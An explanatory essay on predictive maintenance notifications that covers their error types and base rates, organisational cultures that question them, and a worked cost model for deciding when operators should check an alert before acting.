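# Questioning predictive maintenance systems: operators, training and organisational culture

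## Predictive maintenance systems and their notifications

Predictive maintenance means timing repairs by the measured condition of a machine. Sensors record quantities such as vibration, temperature and pressure. A predictive maintenance system is software that uses these data to estimate whether and when the machine will need work. It sends a notification when it detects signs of a problem. Someone then has to judge whether the notification is correct, since some are wrong, and decide what to do.

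Two older approaches remain in use alongside predictive maintenance. Reactive maintenance means running equipment until it breaks. According to *Maintenance Approaches*, a guide from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, this looks cheap while the equipment is new, but later costs include overtime, a large stock of spare parts and damage to neighbouring components. Preventive maintenance means servicing parts at fixed intervals of calendar or running time. The guide puts its average saving over a purely reactive programme at 12 to 18 percent, though crews also do unnecessary work and sometimes damage equipment in the process.

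Engine oil shows how predictive maintenance differs from maintenance on a fixed schedule. Most drivers change their oil every 3,000 to 5,000 miles, regardless of its condition. A driver who sent samples for analysis might get to 10,000 miles. The analysis may cost too much to be worthwhile for one car, but it makes more sense for a large compressor that holds gallons of oil. Statistics on how long bearings last are useful for a whole population, but, as *Reconfigurable ADAMS Modeling of Localized Bearing Defects* points out, they cannot predict when an individual bearing will start to fail. Predicting that requires measurements of the bearing itself.

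### One notification, from bearing to work order

Bearings are a natural example, since *AI-Driven Resilient Fault Diagnosis of Bearings in Rotating Machinery* attributes 45 to 55 percent of failures in rotating machines to them. A pump's rolling bearing has an inner ring that turns with the shaft, an outer ring that sits in the housing, and balls or rollers between them. *Evaluation of the Diagnostic Sensitivity of Digital Vibration Sensors* describes how a layer of grease separates the metal surfaces in a healthy bearing and only the highest peaks of roughness touch, producing hundreds of tiny pulses. Damage makes the vibration stronger, and an accelerometer, a small vibration sensor on the pump housing, detects the change.

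The frequency of the vibration matters as well as its strength. *Evaluation of a Condition Monitoring Algorithm for Early Bearing Fault Detection* divides bearing damage into four stages. A small crack shows up at high frequencies. In the two most severe stages, lower frequencies also appear, which depend on how often the rolling elements pass the damaged spot. In one laboratory run that *A New Heavy-Duty Bearing Degradation Evaluation Method with Multi-Domain Features* analyses, the shaft turned 2,000 times a minute and the frequency to look for was 236 roller passes over the defect a second, or about seven per turn. The equipment recorded the vibration every ten minutes until the bearing was close to failure. The first 500 recordings, about three and a half days, looked stable. The fluctuations then grew and became obvious around the 700th recording, but only about the last ten showed that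 the bearing was close to failure. Early damage was hard to see in the raw signal, so a model has to process the signal first.

The simplest method tested in *ECNN* (2025), a study of industrial pumps, averages a pump's vibration along three axes during normal running. For each new sample, it computes the mean squared difference from that average, ε. It classes the pump as normal if ε is below a limit T, and as abnormal otherwise. Each pump needs its own T, set from its normal data. More elaborate models replace the average with something learned, but they too usually compare a number with a limit.

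When ε passes T, the notification names the pump, the time, the measurement and perhaps a suspected fault. *Integrating AI-Powered Prescriptive Maintenance With CMMS, EAM And ERP Systems* (Maldeniya, 2026) lists the maintenance team's three choices as inspecting the machine, scheduling a repair or taking it out of service. If the team chooses repair, someone opens a work order (an instruction to do a particular job) in the computerised maintenance management system, the database where the plant plans and records such jobs.

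### Three kinds of output

The number a notification is based on can be one of three different quantities, and an operator who confuses them will infer more from it than it supports.

A threshold rule compares one measurement with one limit, so anyone can see why a notification came. The rule doesn't identify the underlying cause, though, and whether the notification deserves attention depends on who chose the limit and how. Alghtus, Gannan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps*, applied two limits to data from a large pump in a petrochemical plant on the Gulf. The engineers' fixed limit for vibration, 5.0 millimetres per second, flagged no readings, while an adaptive limit of 1.64 flagged 37. The adaptive limit was set at the 95th percentile of past readings, a level that about five readings in a hundred exceed whether the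 pump is healthy or failing. The study presents this limit as far more sensitive, but the higher count alone does not show that it detects faults better.

An anomaly score measures how far a machine's behaviour departs from its own history or from that of similar machines. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three terms that are confused in everyday speech. An anomaly is a significant deviation from the normal state, a fault is a deviation beyond what the equipment's specification permits, and a failure is a fault that permanently disrupts the equipment's function. A high score shows only that there is an anomaly, and a pump doing an unusual job on a hot day may score high with nothing wrong. The score does not show whether there is a fault, which component has it or how severe it is. However, the method can detect problems that nobody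 thought to write a rule for.

Remaining useful life is an estimate of the time until a machine can no longer do its work. Some models compute it directly from sensor readings, while others use an index of the machine's health or compare the machine with the histories of similar ones. A simpler variant predicts only whether a failure will occur within a set period; Pashami and colleagues mention a three-month period for the air systems of city buses. A remaining-life estimate is the most convenient output for a planner and the easiest to over-trust. An estimate of forty days does not by itself show the margin of error, the load the model assumed or which part will fail. Identical machines under similar conditions can last very different lengths of time. Checking the estimate properly requires waiting until the machine wears out, which can take years.

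### False alarms, misses and wrong diagnoses

A predictive maintenance system can be wrong in three ways. A false alarm is a notification when nothing is wrong with the machine. A miss is a developing fault that the system does not report. A wrong diagnosis is a notification that correctly indicates that something is failing but names the wrong fault or remedy.

Lowering an alarm limit catches more faults but produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. The likelihood that a notification is right also depends on how rare faults are. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reproduces the instructions given to an experimental assistant, which cover both risks: waiting too long over certain faults can end in a critical breakdown, while a wrong prediction wastes time and makes the human lose trust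 in the assistant.

Wrong diagnoses arise because different faults can have similar symptoms. One question in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of how well language models recommend maintenance actions, lists conditions that an air-handling unit has met for two hours and asks for the most likely cause. The options include a wrong command from the control system, a loose or broken belt and vanes at the wrong angle, each of which needs a different repair. Pashami and colleagues write that after a wrong diagnosis, the crew usually replaces a healthy component and the failure still occurs.

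The first possible cause of the errors is the measurement itself. Sensors fail or drift, and data loggers drop values. A working sensor can also pick up vibration from the wrong machine. *In-Situ Fault Detection of Submerged Pump Impellers Using Encapsulated Accelerometers* (2025) lists contamination from adjacent machinery among the difficulties of vibration data from oil pumps. Some real damage barely shows up in the data. In the experiments of *The Effect of Defect Size and Location in Roller Bearing Fault Detection*, one roller defect and several inner-ring defects caused no impacts at any speed tested, and the standard vibration methods could not detect them. One defect had to be lengthened to about 20 millimetres, across the full width of the ring, before the rollers dropped into it and struck metal. A plant that relies on vibration alone would miss such faults however good its model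 was.

Changed operating conditions are another common cause of notifications. In *Short-Horizon Predictive Maintenance of Industrial Pumps Using Time-Series Features and Machine Learning* (2025), a pump's vibration passed the adaptive limit in short bursts, often while the load was rising, but stayed far below the critical level. The pump was working harder, which is not a sign of damage. New materials and parts can have a similar effect. A bearing's vibration depends on its geometry, its contact surfaces and the way the load spreads through the machine, so a replacement of a different make may have a different normal vibration. A model trained on the old bearing then compares the new one with an outdated baseline.

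The hardest problem to solve is the shortage of failures to learn from. Few machines break in well-run plants, and the records of those failures are poor. *Plant Memory* (2026) describes a typical export from a maintenance database as a list of parts and costs that rarely includes why the equipment failed or what fixed it. Researchers therefore simulate failures. Alghtus and colleagues raised one sensor value at a time to between 15 and 35 percent above its fixed limit and had their models detect the altered readings. Real faults may not appear as a single reading so far above its limit.

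The accuracy figures in that study also need careful interpretation. A random forest model classified the original pump data with 100 percent accuracy, but the correct answers came from applying the two limits to the same readings that the model received. The model had relearned a threshold rule, so the figure is no evidence that it could predict a breakdown. A support vector machine classified 97 to 99 percent of readings correctly but found between none and two thirds of the unusual ones, depending on the sensor. Its accuracy was high because almost all the readings were normal.

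### Who receives notifications

*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes two companies in which different people receive notifications from predictive maintenance systems. In the chassis division of a German car manufacturer, notifications from threshold rules go to the plant operator, who also starts and stops the plant, prepares production runs and does basic repairs. During testing, many notifications were false alarms. Each notification required an inspection at the machine, so operators often collected them and dealt with the urgent ones first.

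The second company makes pumps that send data back from its customers' sites. Customers' operators can use the monitoring tool, but many customers leave monitoring to the manufacturer's service team, where electricians and mechatronic engineers work with data analysts. Some of the team's notifications come from threshold rules and others from an anomaly detector. The team's operators know the data well, but they may have to ask the customer what the pump was doing at the time of the notification.

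### What the systems do now

The newest products add a language model that describes the machine's condition in ordinary words. Siemens (2025) combined such an assistant with its Senseye Predictive Maintenance software, and reports that pilot users saved an average of 25 percent of the time they spent on reactive maintenance. Siemens sells the software and gives no details of the pilots in its announcement. IBM (2025) released the software behind a similar product, Maximo Condition Insight, on 24 December 2025.

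*Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's Condition Insight system. Conventional software first condenses work orders, meter readings and engineering knowledge about failures into a structured summary. The language model receives only this summary. It writes an explanation with recommendations and labels the machine "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data", and a separate set of fixed rules checks the label. In a trial on about 1,500 machines and other assets at 14 sites, a substantial portion were labelled "Not Enough Data". The system produced a summary in 15 to 30 seconds, while practitioners estimated that gathering the same evidence by hand took 20 to 30 minutes. Practitioners who overruled the system did so mainly because of local knowledge or planned changes in operation.

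A second language model judged that fewer than one in a hundred statements in the summary lacked support. That measures faithfulness to the records, which may themselves be wrong or incomplete. *Plant Memory* also cautions that an assistant reading raw maintenance records can base a confident answer on a misread abbreviation. The count does not measure whether a fluent explanation improves the operator's decision.

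Some systems go beyond explanation and help plan the maintenance. *Prescriptive Agents based on RAG for Automated Maintenance (PARAM)* (Harbola, 2025) presents an experimental system that analyses bearing vibration and produces inspection checklists, parts requirements and a timetable. IBM has announced that its software will soon create work orders with minimal user intervention. Maldeniya advises plants to begin with drafts that a person approves, and to automate more only after validating the controls.

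## What a questioning culture consists of

Having a person approve draft work orders is a safeguard only if that person sometimes rejects one. In *Keeping the organization in the loop*, Herrmann and Pfeiffer (2022) argue that whether that happens depends less on the individual than on the organisation around them. They propose an "organizational culture of reflexive PM [predictive maintenance] use", in which people use the system while regularly asking whether its output is right, and whether the system or the way they use it should change.

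Questioning a system differs from both trusting and distrusting it, as a rule from a car manufacturer's maintenance project shows. *Intervening Interaction* (Herrmann and Nierhoff, 2018) describes the rule, which states that if the pressure in the coolant tube rises by more than 50 percent, the tube might be kinked. Suppose the rule produces a notification. An operator who trusts the system orders a new tube without looking at the old one. An operator who distrusts it closes the notification unread, because last week's were false alarms. An operator who questions it checks the tube, finds it straight, and asks why the pressure rose and whether the limit suits this robot.

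Reflexive use often ends with the operator doing exactly what the notification recommends, so the number of notifications that operators overrule is a poor measure of it. Someone who distrusts the system overrules it constantly and learns nothing about it. At the pump manufacturer in Herrmann's 2026 chapter, technicians and data analysts assume that the anomaly detector can be wrong, and even when it is right, they expect to be able to work out what it detected.

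### Two questions for every notification

According to Herrmann and Pfeiffer, every notification and every failure to notify raises the questions of whether the machine needs maintenance and whether the predictive maintenance system needs adjusting.

Whether the machine needs work and whether the system needs changing are separate questions. If a notification leads the operator to a kinked tube in good time, the machine needs work and the system can stay as it is. If the tube is straight, the machine needs nothing, but the limit that triggered the notification may be wrong. A tube that kinks without any notification calls for a repair and probably a new rule. Even a correct notification can reveal a fault in the system, for instance if it arrives only ten minutes before the line stops.

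Herrmann and Nierhoff assess a notification in more detail, asking whether there is a real problem, whether the notification came at a suitable time, whether the system estimated the remaining time properly, and whether it assumed the right cause. Asking the last question can reveal a wrong diagnosis, but none of the four can reveal a missed fault, because they all start from a notification. Someone has to find the fault by other means and then think to report that no notification came.

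The question about the system is easier to skip, because a broken machine stops production, whereas a badly set limit only wastes a little time on each occasion. Answering that question also takes more people. At the chassis plant that Herrmann and Pfeiffer studied, an operator who found a false alarm could not correct the system without the master craftsman, specialised workshops and the key user, an employee with special authority over the system. Some adjustments are small, such as removing stray readings from the data or moving a limit. Others require the developers to return and retrain a model on a larger set of failures, which is possible only if somebody has documented those failures.

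### What the organisation has to provide

Herrmann and Pfeiffer discuss the culture itself in a single paragraph, where they set several conditions. They observe that people generally accept the need to assess the system's output critically, but they think critical assessment must also become part of the organisation's values.

Herrmann's chapter helps to explain why they speak of values when a written rule might seem enough. Management's regulations take effect only as far as they become conventions, patterns of behaviour that a group expects of its members. A plant could formally allow operators to overrule notifications, yet nobody on a particular shift might do so because the foreman treats every objection as a waste of time. Herrmann therefore adds that employees need to know their peers and supervisors will appreciate a challenge to the system.

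The next condition is shared responsibility for risk. One way to test a suspected false alarm is to ignore it and see what happens. Herrmann and Pfeiffer acknowledge that in the worst case such an experiment causes a large-scale shutdown, and that even a well-prepared one may cost money. They want several parties to share responsibility for experiments and for changes to the system. They also want no single employee to bear responsibility for a failure, provided he or she stayed within a "clearly defined corridor" set by the organisation. How much this protects employees therefore depends on where the organisation sets the corridor's limits.

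Finally, employees must know that their input could lead to decisions about how the system works. The plant need not adopt every suggestion, and explaining a refusal could be enough. But an operator who has reported the same faulty sensor a dozen times without any reply has little reason to report it again, even if the rules protect them from blame.

The paragraph barely covers ability. Herrmann (2025), in a workshop paper also called *Keeping the organization in the loop*, argues that employees must be free to intervene but also need preparation, encouragement and safeguards. Permission to question a vibration reading is of little use to an operator who cannot interpret it.

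### The four loops

Herrmann and Pfeiffer place this culture within a larger scheme of four feedback loops, each a kind of work that recurs once the system is running. The coolant tube can illustrate all four. Suppose the normal pressure is 2 bar, so the rule sends a notification above 3 bar, and one morning the reading is 3.2 bar.

In the loop of *use*, the operator judges the output and decides what to do with it. The operator reads the notification, inspects the tube and finds a slight kink.

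The loop of *original tasks* is the maintenance work that existed before anyone installed the system. The operator straightens the tube as a stopgap and books a replacement for the weekend, when a crew will have that part of the machine open anyway. Herrmann and Pfeiffer describe a similar case, in which a leaking pipe got an improvised fix first and a proper replacement a week later. When the crew removes the tube, they can see whether the notification identified the right fault, and they should report what they find to whoever judges the system.

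*Customisation* is the loop in which people change the system. Over the following month the robot produces five more notifications, all for a sound tube, and the operator proposes raising the limit to 3.6 bar. Herrmann and Nierhoff suggest trying such a change provisionally while software checks whether past correct notifications would still occur. Here the check counts against the proposal, because the robot would now miss the real kink at 3.2 bar.

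The remaining loop deals with *changes in context*. The purchasing department has switched to a thicker coolant, which raised the normal pressure to 2.6 bar, so small fluctuations now cross the old limit. Applying the 50 percent rule to the new normal pressure gives a limit of 3.9 bar. That limit would also fail the check against past notifications, but the record of the kink dates from the old coolant and is weak evidence about the new one. Only someone who knows about the purchase can interpret the result correctly.

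Herrmann and Pfeiffer base much of their argument on this last loop. In 2018, Herrmann and Nierhoff had described two possibilities: a few experts or a machine-learning method would adjust the rules only during a short introductory phase, or many experienced people would adjust them continuously. By 2022, Herrmann and Pfeiffer had settled on continuous adjustment, arguing that suppliers, parts and contracts keep changing even if notifications and repairs become a stable routine.

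Herrmann and Pfeiffer argue that even if a model could retrain itself on the new coolant's readings, someone would still have to decide when it retrains and on which data, and that it can be wiser to freeze a model for a time. They have a point, because a model that retrained on a month of readings from a kinked tube could learn to treat the kink as normal. But this shows only that some people must keep watching the system. A small team that hears about every change of supplier might do that as well as a whole workforce in the habit of questioning notifications. The case for involving operators therefore has to depend on what they know that the team does not, such as the peculiarities of a particular robot.

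### Older forms of the idea

Much of this has a history outside predictive maintenance. *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), the philosopher Donald Schön's study of how professionals think while they work, describes a practitioner who meets an uncertain situation and allows himself to feel "surprise, puzzlement, or confusion". He reflects on the situation and on the understandings implicit in his own behaviour, then carries out an experiment that changes both. The operator who examines the tube and then the limit does much the same.

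Schön's account is less helpful where nothing surprising happens. The introduction to John Bennett's interview with Schön, in *Bringing Design to Software*, describes reflection-in-action as a shift that occurs when a surprise interrupts skilled performance. A false alarm may surprise an operator, but a plausible notification with the wrong diagnosis usually will not, and a miss gives no sign until the machine fails. A plant that relied on surprise to prompt questions would overlook those errors, which is a reason to ask the questions regularly.

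Schön also developed the idea of double-loop learning with the organisational theorist Chris Argyris. Single-loop learning corrects an error within an existing rule or goal, while double-loop learning revises the rule or goal itself. Argyris's standard illustration of single-loop learning was a thermostat, which turns the heating on when the room is too cold but cannot assess whether its temperature setting is right. Replacing a kinked tube is single-loop learning, and reconsidering the 50 percent limit comes close to double-loop learning.

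Research on high-reliability organisations shifted attention from the individual to the group. These organisations, such as aircraft carriers, work under dangerous conditions but have fewer serious accidents than one would expect. *Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) introduced the term "collective mindfulness" for what members of these organisations do to stop small errors from growing. Two of the five principles in *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) bear directly on reflexive use. Preoccupation with failure means treating any lapse as a possible sign that something is wrong with the whole system. Reluctance to simplify means being slow to accept that a familiar-looking event is what it seems.

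Their main example is the Cerro Grande fire of May 2000 in New Mexico, which began as a planned burn of 300 acres. The burn boss, who was in charge, had used a scoring system to rate the burn's difficulty. He scored each factor as 1, 2 or 3, but the National Park Service's scale was 1, 3 or 5. The wrong scale was on the internet, and nobody at the five federal agencies concerned had noticed. He used it correctly and got a rating of low to moderate. The right scale would have given moderate to high, which requires more firefighters on site and in reserve, and he was not qualified to lead a high-complexity burn. The ratings were also weeks old by the day of the fire. The fire eventually burned 48,000 acres and destroyed 235 homes.

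The case is a clear example of careful people using a tool that none of them had evaluated to assess a situation. However, it does not involve machine learning, and Weick and Sutcliffe chose it knowing how it ended. The scale was also only one of many things that went wrong, including a dispatcher who would not approve a fresh crew and winds of up to 50 miles an hour.

The closest earlier wording comes from the nuclear industry. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), also known as INSAG-4, the group said it expected individuals to have a questioning attitude, take a rigorous and prudent approach, and communicate. It listed eleven questions for workers to ask before a safety-related task, such as "Are there any unusual circumstances?" and "What can go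 wrong?" It expected workers to answer these almost automatically for routine work and to think more deliberately about anything new. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still lists a questioning attitude among the traits of a good safety culture, and defines it partly as avoiding complacency.

The group also anticipated Herrmann and Pfeiffer's division of labour by giving safety culture two components, a framework that management is responsible for and the response of staff within it. But it paired questioning with obedience more than Herrmann and Pfeiffer do. Its rigorous approach includes following procedures and not taking shortcuts, and a worker who meets a problem should stop, think and seek help.

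The nuclear idea is an imperfect model for predictive maintenance. In a nuclear plant, questioning normally leads to caution, because the worker stops before doing something dangerous. An operator who questions a maintenance notification may instead decide to keep the machine running. If the operator is wrong, the questioning has removed a protection. Herrmann and Pfeiffer, who cite neither Argyris nor INSAG-4, address this danger through their corridor and shared responsibility, whereas the nuclear group could simply rank safety above production.

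### What the case studies can support

The account draws on three sites. Herrmann and Pfeiffer's article uses a chassis plant and a van plant, and Herrmann's chapter uses the same chassis plant and the pump manufacturer.

| Site | Material | Predictive maintenance system |
|---|---|---|
| Chassis plant, about 1,500 employees | Four interviews in 2017; the company's project documents | Threshold rules written by staff; machine learning only a prospect |
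| Van plant, about 15,000 employees | 28 interviews, four group discussions, six feedback workshops, workplace observations and surveys, from a study in 2016 | Introduction directed from headquarters, mainly for assembly and the body shop |
| Pump manufacturer's customer service division | Interviews and group discussions | Threshold rules and a machine-learning anomaly detector, both in use |

The four people interviewed at the chassis plant were a plant operator, a master craftsman, a systems specialist and a planner, all with responsibilities in the project. The range of roles is useful, but only one person spoke for the operators, and nobody spoke for those who had no part in introducing the system. The researchers derived 77 challenges from these interviews. That number shows how much a plant has to think about, but not how often each problem occurred or how much harm it did.

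The van plant supplied far more material, but most of it was not about predictive maintenance. That was one of several topics in the original study, which examined what employees thought of Industry 4.0, a German term for the digital networking of factories. Herrmann and Pfeiffer later reinterpreted both sets of material together, one from business informatics and the other from sociology. Rereading old interviews can reveal patterns that the first analysis missed, but it can't answer questions that nobody asked at the time, such as whether an operator had ever kept quiet about a false alarm for fear of blame.

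A further difficulty for an article about artificial intelligence is that the chassis plant's system used rules drawn from the staff's own experience. Herrmann and Pfeiffer reasoned that machine learning could write the rules instead, given enough sufficiently detailed data, but the people they interviewed were not yet working with such a system. A learned model gives operators much less to challenge than a 50 percent rule, which they can read. The pump manufacturer's case partly addresses this difficulty, because its staff question a learned anomaly detector and convert some of its findings into readable rules. But its team includes data analysts, whom a typical shop floor does not have.

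None of the studies compared outcomes, such as breakdowns, costs or the share of correct decisions, between plants with a questioning culture and plants without one. The nearest evidence comes from the van plant, where headquarters decided to control all the robots centrally and simultaneously, and numerous technical problems followed, some of them expensive. This is a reason to be wary of imposing a system from above, but it concerns standardised robot software, not how operators treated notifications.

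The interviewees also disagreed. Herrmann reports that some hoped to install the system as one more tool, with minimal changes to the organisation. Some thought quality control was necessary only during introduction and testing, while others expected it to be permanent. He acknowledges that the organisational patterns he describes lack empirical support and that there are still no methods for measuring success.

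In a follow-up study, *Keeping the Organization in the Loop as a General Concept*, Herrmann and Pfeiffer (2023) tested how far the scheme extends beyond factories by comparing it with published work on artificial intelligence in radiology. They found several overlaps and made additions to the scheme, including supervision and quality assurance. The result suggests that the scheme covers tasks that other organisations also face. Because the study was a literature review, it could not show that organisations that attend to those tasks make better decisions.

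The conditions are best read as a well-informed proposal. They are plausible and agree with both what staff at the sites described and older work on safety, but it is an open question whether a plant that met them would have fewer breakdowns. Herrmann has since become more cautious about the benefits. In his 2025 paper he writes that we cannot assume employees are willing to oversee such a system. He also concedes that their oversight can make results worse, since people and software together do not always do better than the software alone.

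## When questioning a notification pays

If human oversight can make results worse, a plant needs a way to tell when a check is worth making. That depends on how many notifications are right, what a check, a repair and a breakdown cost, and how many real faults the check misses. An invented plant with fictitious figures and prices can show how these quantities combine, but a real plant would have to substitute its own.

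### How often a notification is right

In a hypothetical plant with 1,000 similar machines, 10 are developing a fault. The plant's predictive maintenance system detects 90 percent of faults and wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy machines. On average, it therefore sends 58.5 notifications, 9 for the 10 failing machines and 49.5 for the 990 healthy ones. When an operator receives a notification, the chance that the machine has a fault is only about 15 percent.

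The 90 percent is the share of faults that lead to a notification. It is easily confused with the share of notifications that point to a fault, which is the figure the operator needs. Healthy machines outnumber failing ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the notifications. The supplier could truthfully call the system 95 percent accurate, since it classifies about 950 of the 1,000 machines correctly, but a system that never sent a notification would be 99 percent accurate.

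The base rate is the share of machines that have a fault, regardless of what the system reports. Suppose the plant installs the same software in an older workshop, where 100 of 1,000 machines are developing a fault. The system now sends 90 correct notifications and 45 false alarms, so 67 percent of its notifications are correct. Because this percentage depends on the base rate as well as the software, a plant can't take it from a supplier's brochure or another site, and its own percentage will change as its machines age.

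Getting no notification is much more informative than getting one. In the original plant, the system sends no notification for an average of 941.5 machines, one of which has a fault. A machine's risk of having a fault is 1 in 100 before the plant consults the system, and falls to about 1 in 940 if the system sends no notification. The missed fault may still lead to a breakdown, but an operator looking for it would inspect an average of about 470 healthy machines before finding it.

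This reassurance holds only for faults the system can detect. The lack of a vibration alert is no evidence against roller defects that barely affect vibration.

### The cost rule

An operator who receives a notification can repair the machine at once, check it first, or do nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the notification is right, *R* the cost of a planned repair, *I* the cost of a check, *B* the cost of a breakdown, and *m* the share of real faults that a check misses. In the invented plant, *R* is 5,000 euros, *I* is 500 euros, *B* is 100,000 euros and *m* is 5 percent.

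Repairing at once costs *R*, whether or not the machine has a fault. Checking first costs *I* every time, and what follows depends on the machine:

- With probability 1 − *p* the machine is healthy, the check finds nothing and there is no further cost.
- With probability *p*(1 − *m*) the check finds a real fault and the plant pays *R* for the repair.
- With probability *pm* the check overlooks a real fault and the plant pays *B* for the breakdown.

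The average cost of checking first is therefore *I* + *p*(1 − *m*)*R* + *pmB*. Checking is the cheaper choice when this sum is less than *R*, which simplifies to:

(1 − *p*)*R* > *I* + *pm*(*B* − *R*)

The left side is the money that checking saves on unnecessary repairs. The right side is the cost of the check plus the extra loss from faults it misses.

With the invented figures, the left side is about 4,230 euros and the right side about 1,230. Checking first costs 2,000 euros per notification on average, against 5,000 for repairing at once. Over 58.5 notifications, checking first saves 175,500 euros. Doing nothing would cost about 15,400 euros per notification.

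Checking a notification first costs more than repairing at once if the check misses more than about 26 percent of real faults, because a missed fault leads the operator to cancel a repair that the machine needed. For example, if an operator only glances through the machine guard and misses half of all faults, checking first costs about 8,600 euros per notification. Even if the glance itself cost nothing, the figure would be about 8,100 euros, still well above the cost of repairing at once.

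The rule also implies that operators should check fewer notifications as the system improves. If the check were perfect, it would pay until *p* reached 90 percent, where the saving on unnecessary repairs (10 percent of 5,000 euros) equals the 500 euros the check costs. With a check that misses 5 percent of faults, the limit falls to 46 percent. Suppose the developers improve the system so that it wrongly flags only 0.5 percent of healthy machines. It then sends about 5 false alarms along with its 9 correct notifications. This raises *p* to 65 percent, which is above the limit, so checking every notification costs the plant more than it saves.

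| Situation in the invented plant | Chance of a fault | Repair at once | Check first | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification from the original system | 15% | €5,000 | €2,000 | €15,400 |
| Notification after the improvement | 65% | €5,000 | €6,800 | €64,500 |
| Notification in the older workshop | 67% | €5,000 | €7,000 | €66,700 |
| No notification from the original system | 0.1% | €5,000 | €510 | €106 |

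Checking is cheaper than doing nothing when *p*(1 − *m*)(*B* − *R*) exceeds *I*, which here means when *p* is above about 0.55 percent. Between that figure and 46 percent, checking is the cheapest of the three choices. This range is wide, so a plant with costs like these needs only a rough estimate of *p*, unless the estimate falls near either end.

The rule makes several simplifications that favour repairing at once. It assumes that a repair always fixes the fault, but a repair based on a wrong diagnosis may not. If 5 percent of the improved system's notifications that correctly reported a fault named the wrong part, repairing at once would cost about 8,200 euros on average. Checking first would then once again be cheaper, provided the check located the real fault. Maintenance crews also sometimes damage working equipment, so an unnecessary repair can cost more than the invoiced amount.

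Other simplifications bias the comparison towards checking. A notification that arrives ten minutes before the line stops may leave no time for a check. The comparison also uses averages. A plant can absorb an occasional loss of 100,000 euros if it saves more than that elsewhere, but savings can't offset an injury, so a rule about money should not decide whether to check when a breakdown could hurt someone.

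### How much checking is enough

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its actual reliability warrants. The human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody can judge whether an operator was complacent without first working out the optimal rate of checking. Operators cannot watch everything, so even one who divides their time perfectly will miss some faults. A missed fault alone therefore does not prove complacency, and an investigator has to show that the operator checked less often than the costs and the system's reliability justified. By the same standard, an operator can also check too often.

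Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the term's use in accident investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's objection that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator, when it "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

The invented plant shows how much the judgement of an operator's decisions depends on which policy is optimal. Inspecting a silent machine there costs 500 euros and prevents an average loss of only about 96 euros, so an operator who never inspects silent machines is right, even though he or she will sooner or later miss a fault that ends in a breakdown. Repairing on every notification without checking wastes 3,000 euros each time in the original plant but is the correct policy in the older workshop.

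Calculating the optimum is harder when an operator has several things to watch. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempted this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention. Applied to data from earlier experiments, it showed that participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty. This result measures a departure from an optimum, as Moray and Inagaki had asked for, but it does not explain why those participants divided their attention as they did.

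The same model had an optimum that did not change with the reliability of the automation, which seems to contradict the claim that a better system should be checked less often. The two results probably concern different decisions. Participants in the simulation continuously divided their attention among tasks, while the cost rule applies to a single notification that has already arrived. Still, the contrast suggests that an optimum for one kind of work may not hold for another.

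The cost of a check also varies with how busy the operator is. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. Operators may sometimes be right to check less at those times. If leaving the line for half an hour would hold up production, the check costs well over 500 euros, and fewer checks are worth making on that shift.

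### Whether people overrule algorithms well

The cost rule assumes that the operator draws the right conclusion from the check. Evidence on how well people overrule algorithms comes mainly from shops, banks, courts and laboratories. In much of it, people see a recommendation and can reject it without gathering new evidence, so it is most relevant to an operator who closes a notification from the control room without a check.

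The field study closest to maintenance, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), let merchants at a car parts retailer overrule a data-driven tool. The merchants' interventions significantly reduced profitability overall. They did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining products.

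In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a similar pattern among judges who set bail. Of the judges studied, 90 percent did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10 percent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Most judges chose when to overrule no better than at random.

People may even intervene where it helps least. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. If a plant's operators behaved the same way, the plant would pay for oversight but get less of it on the notifications that most needed checking.

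Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments tested AI systems much weaker than today's, so the averages are historical. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two, people alone or AI alone, by 0.23. The shortfall was 0.27 on tasks where people chose among fixed options, as an operator with a notification does.

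Whether people or the AI performed better alone matters more than the overall average. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse by 0.54. One set of experiments in the review found both outcomes with an AI that was 73 percent accurate on each task. People identifying birds were 81 percent accurate alone and 90 percent accurate with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent accurate with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation.

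Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the software. If so, improvements in AI since 2023 will have made human intervention harmful in more tasks. Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average, which is discouraging for suppliers who hope that explaining a notification well will help operators judge when to overrule it.

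The results do not apply directly to maintenance. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. An operator who opens a pump and finds a cracked ring has evidence that the system never had. In a plant, "AI alone" means repairing on every notification, which in the invented example costs two and a half times as much as a decent check.

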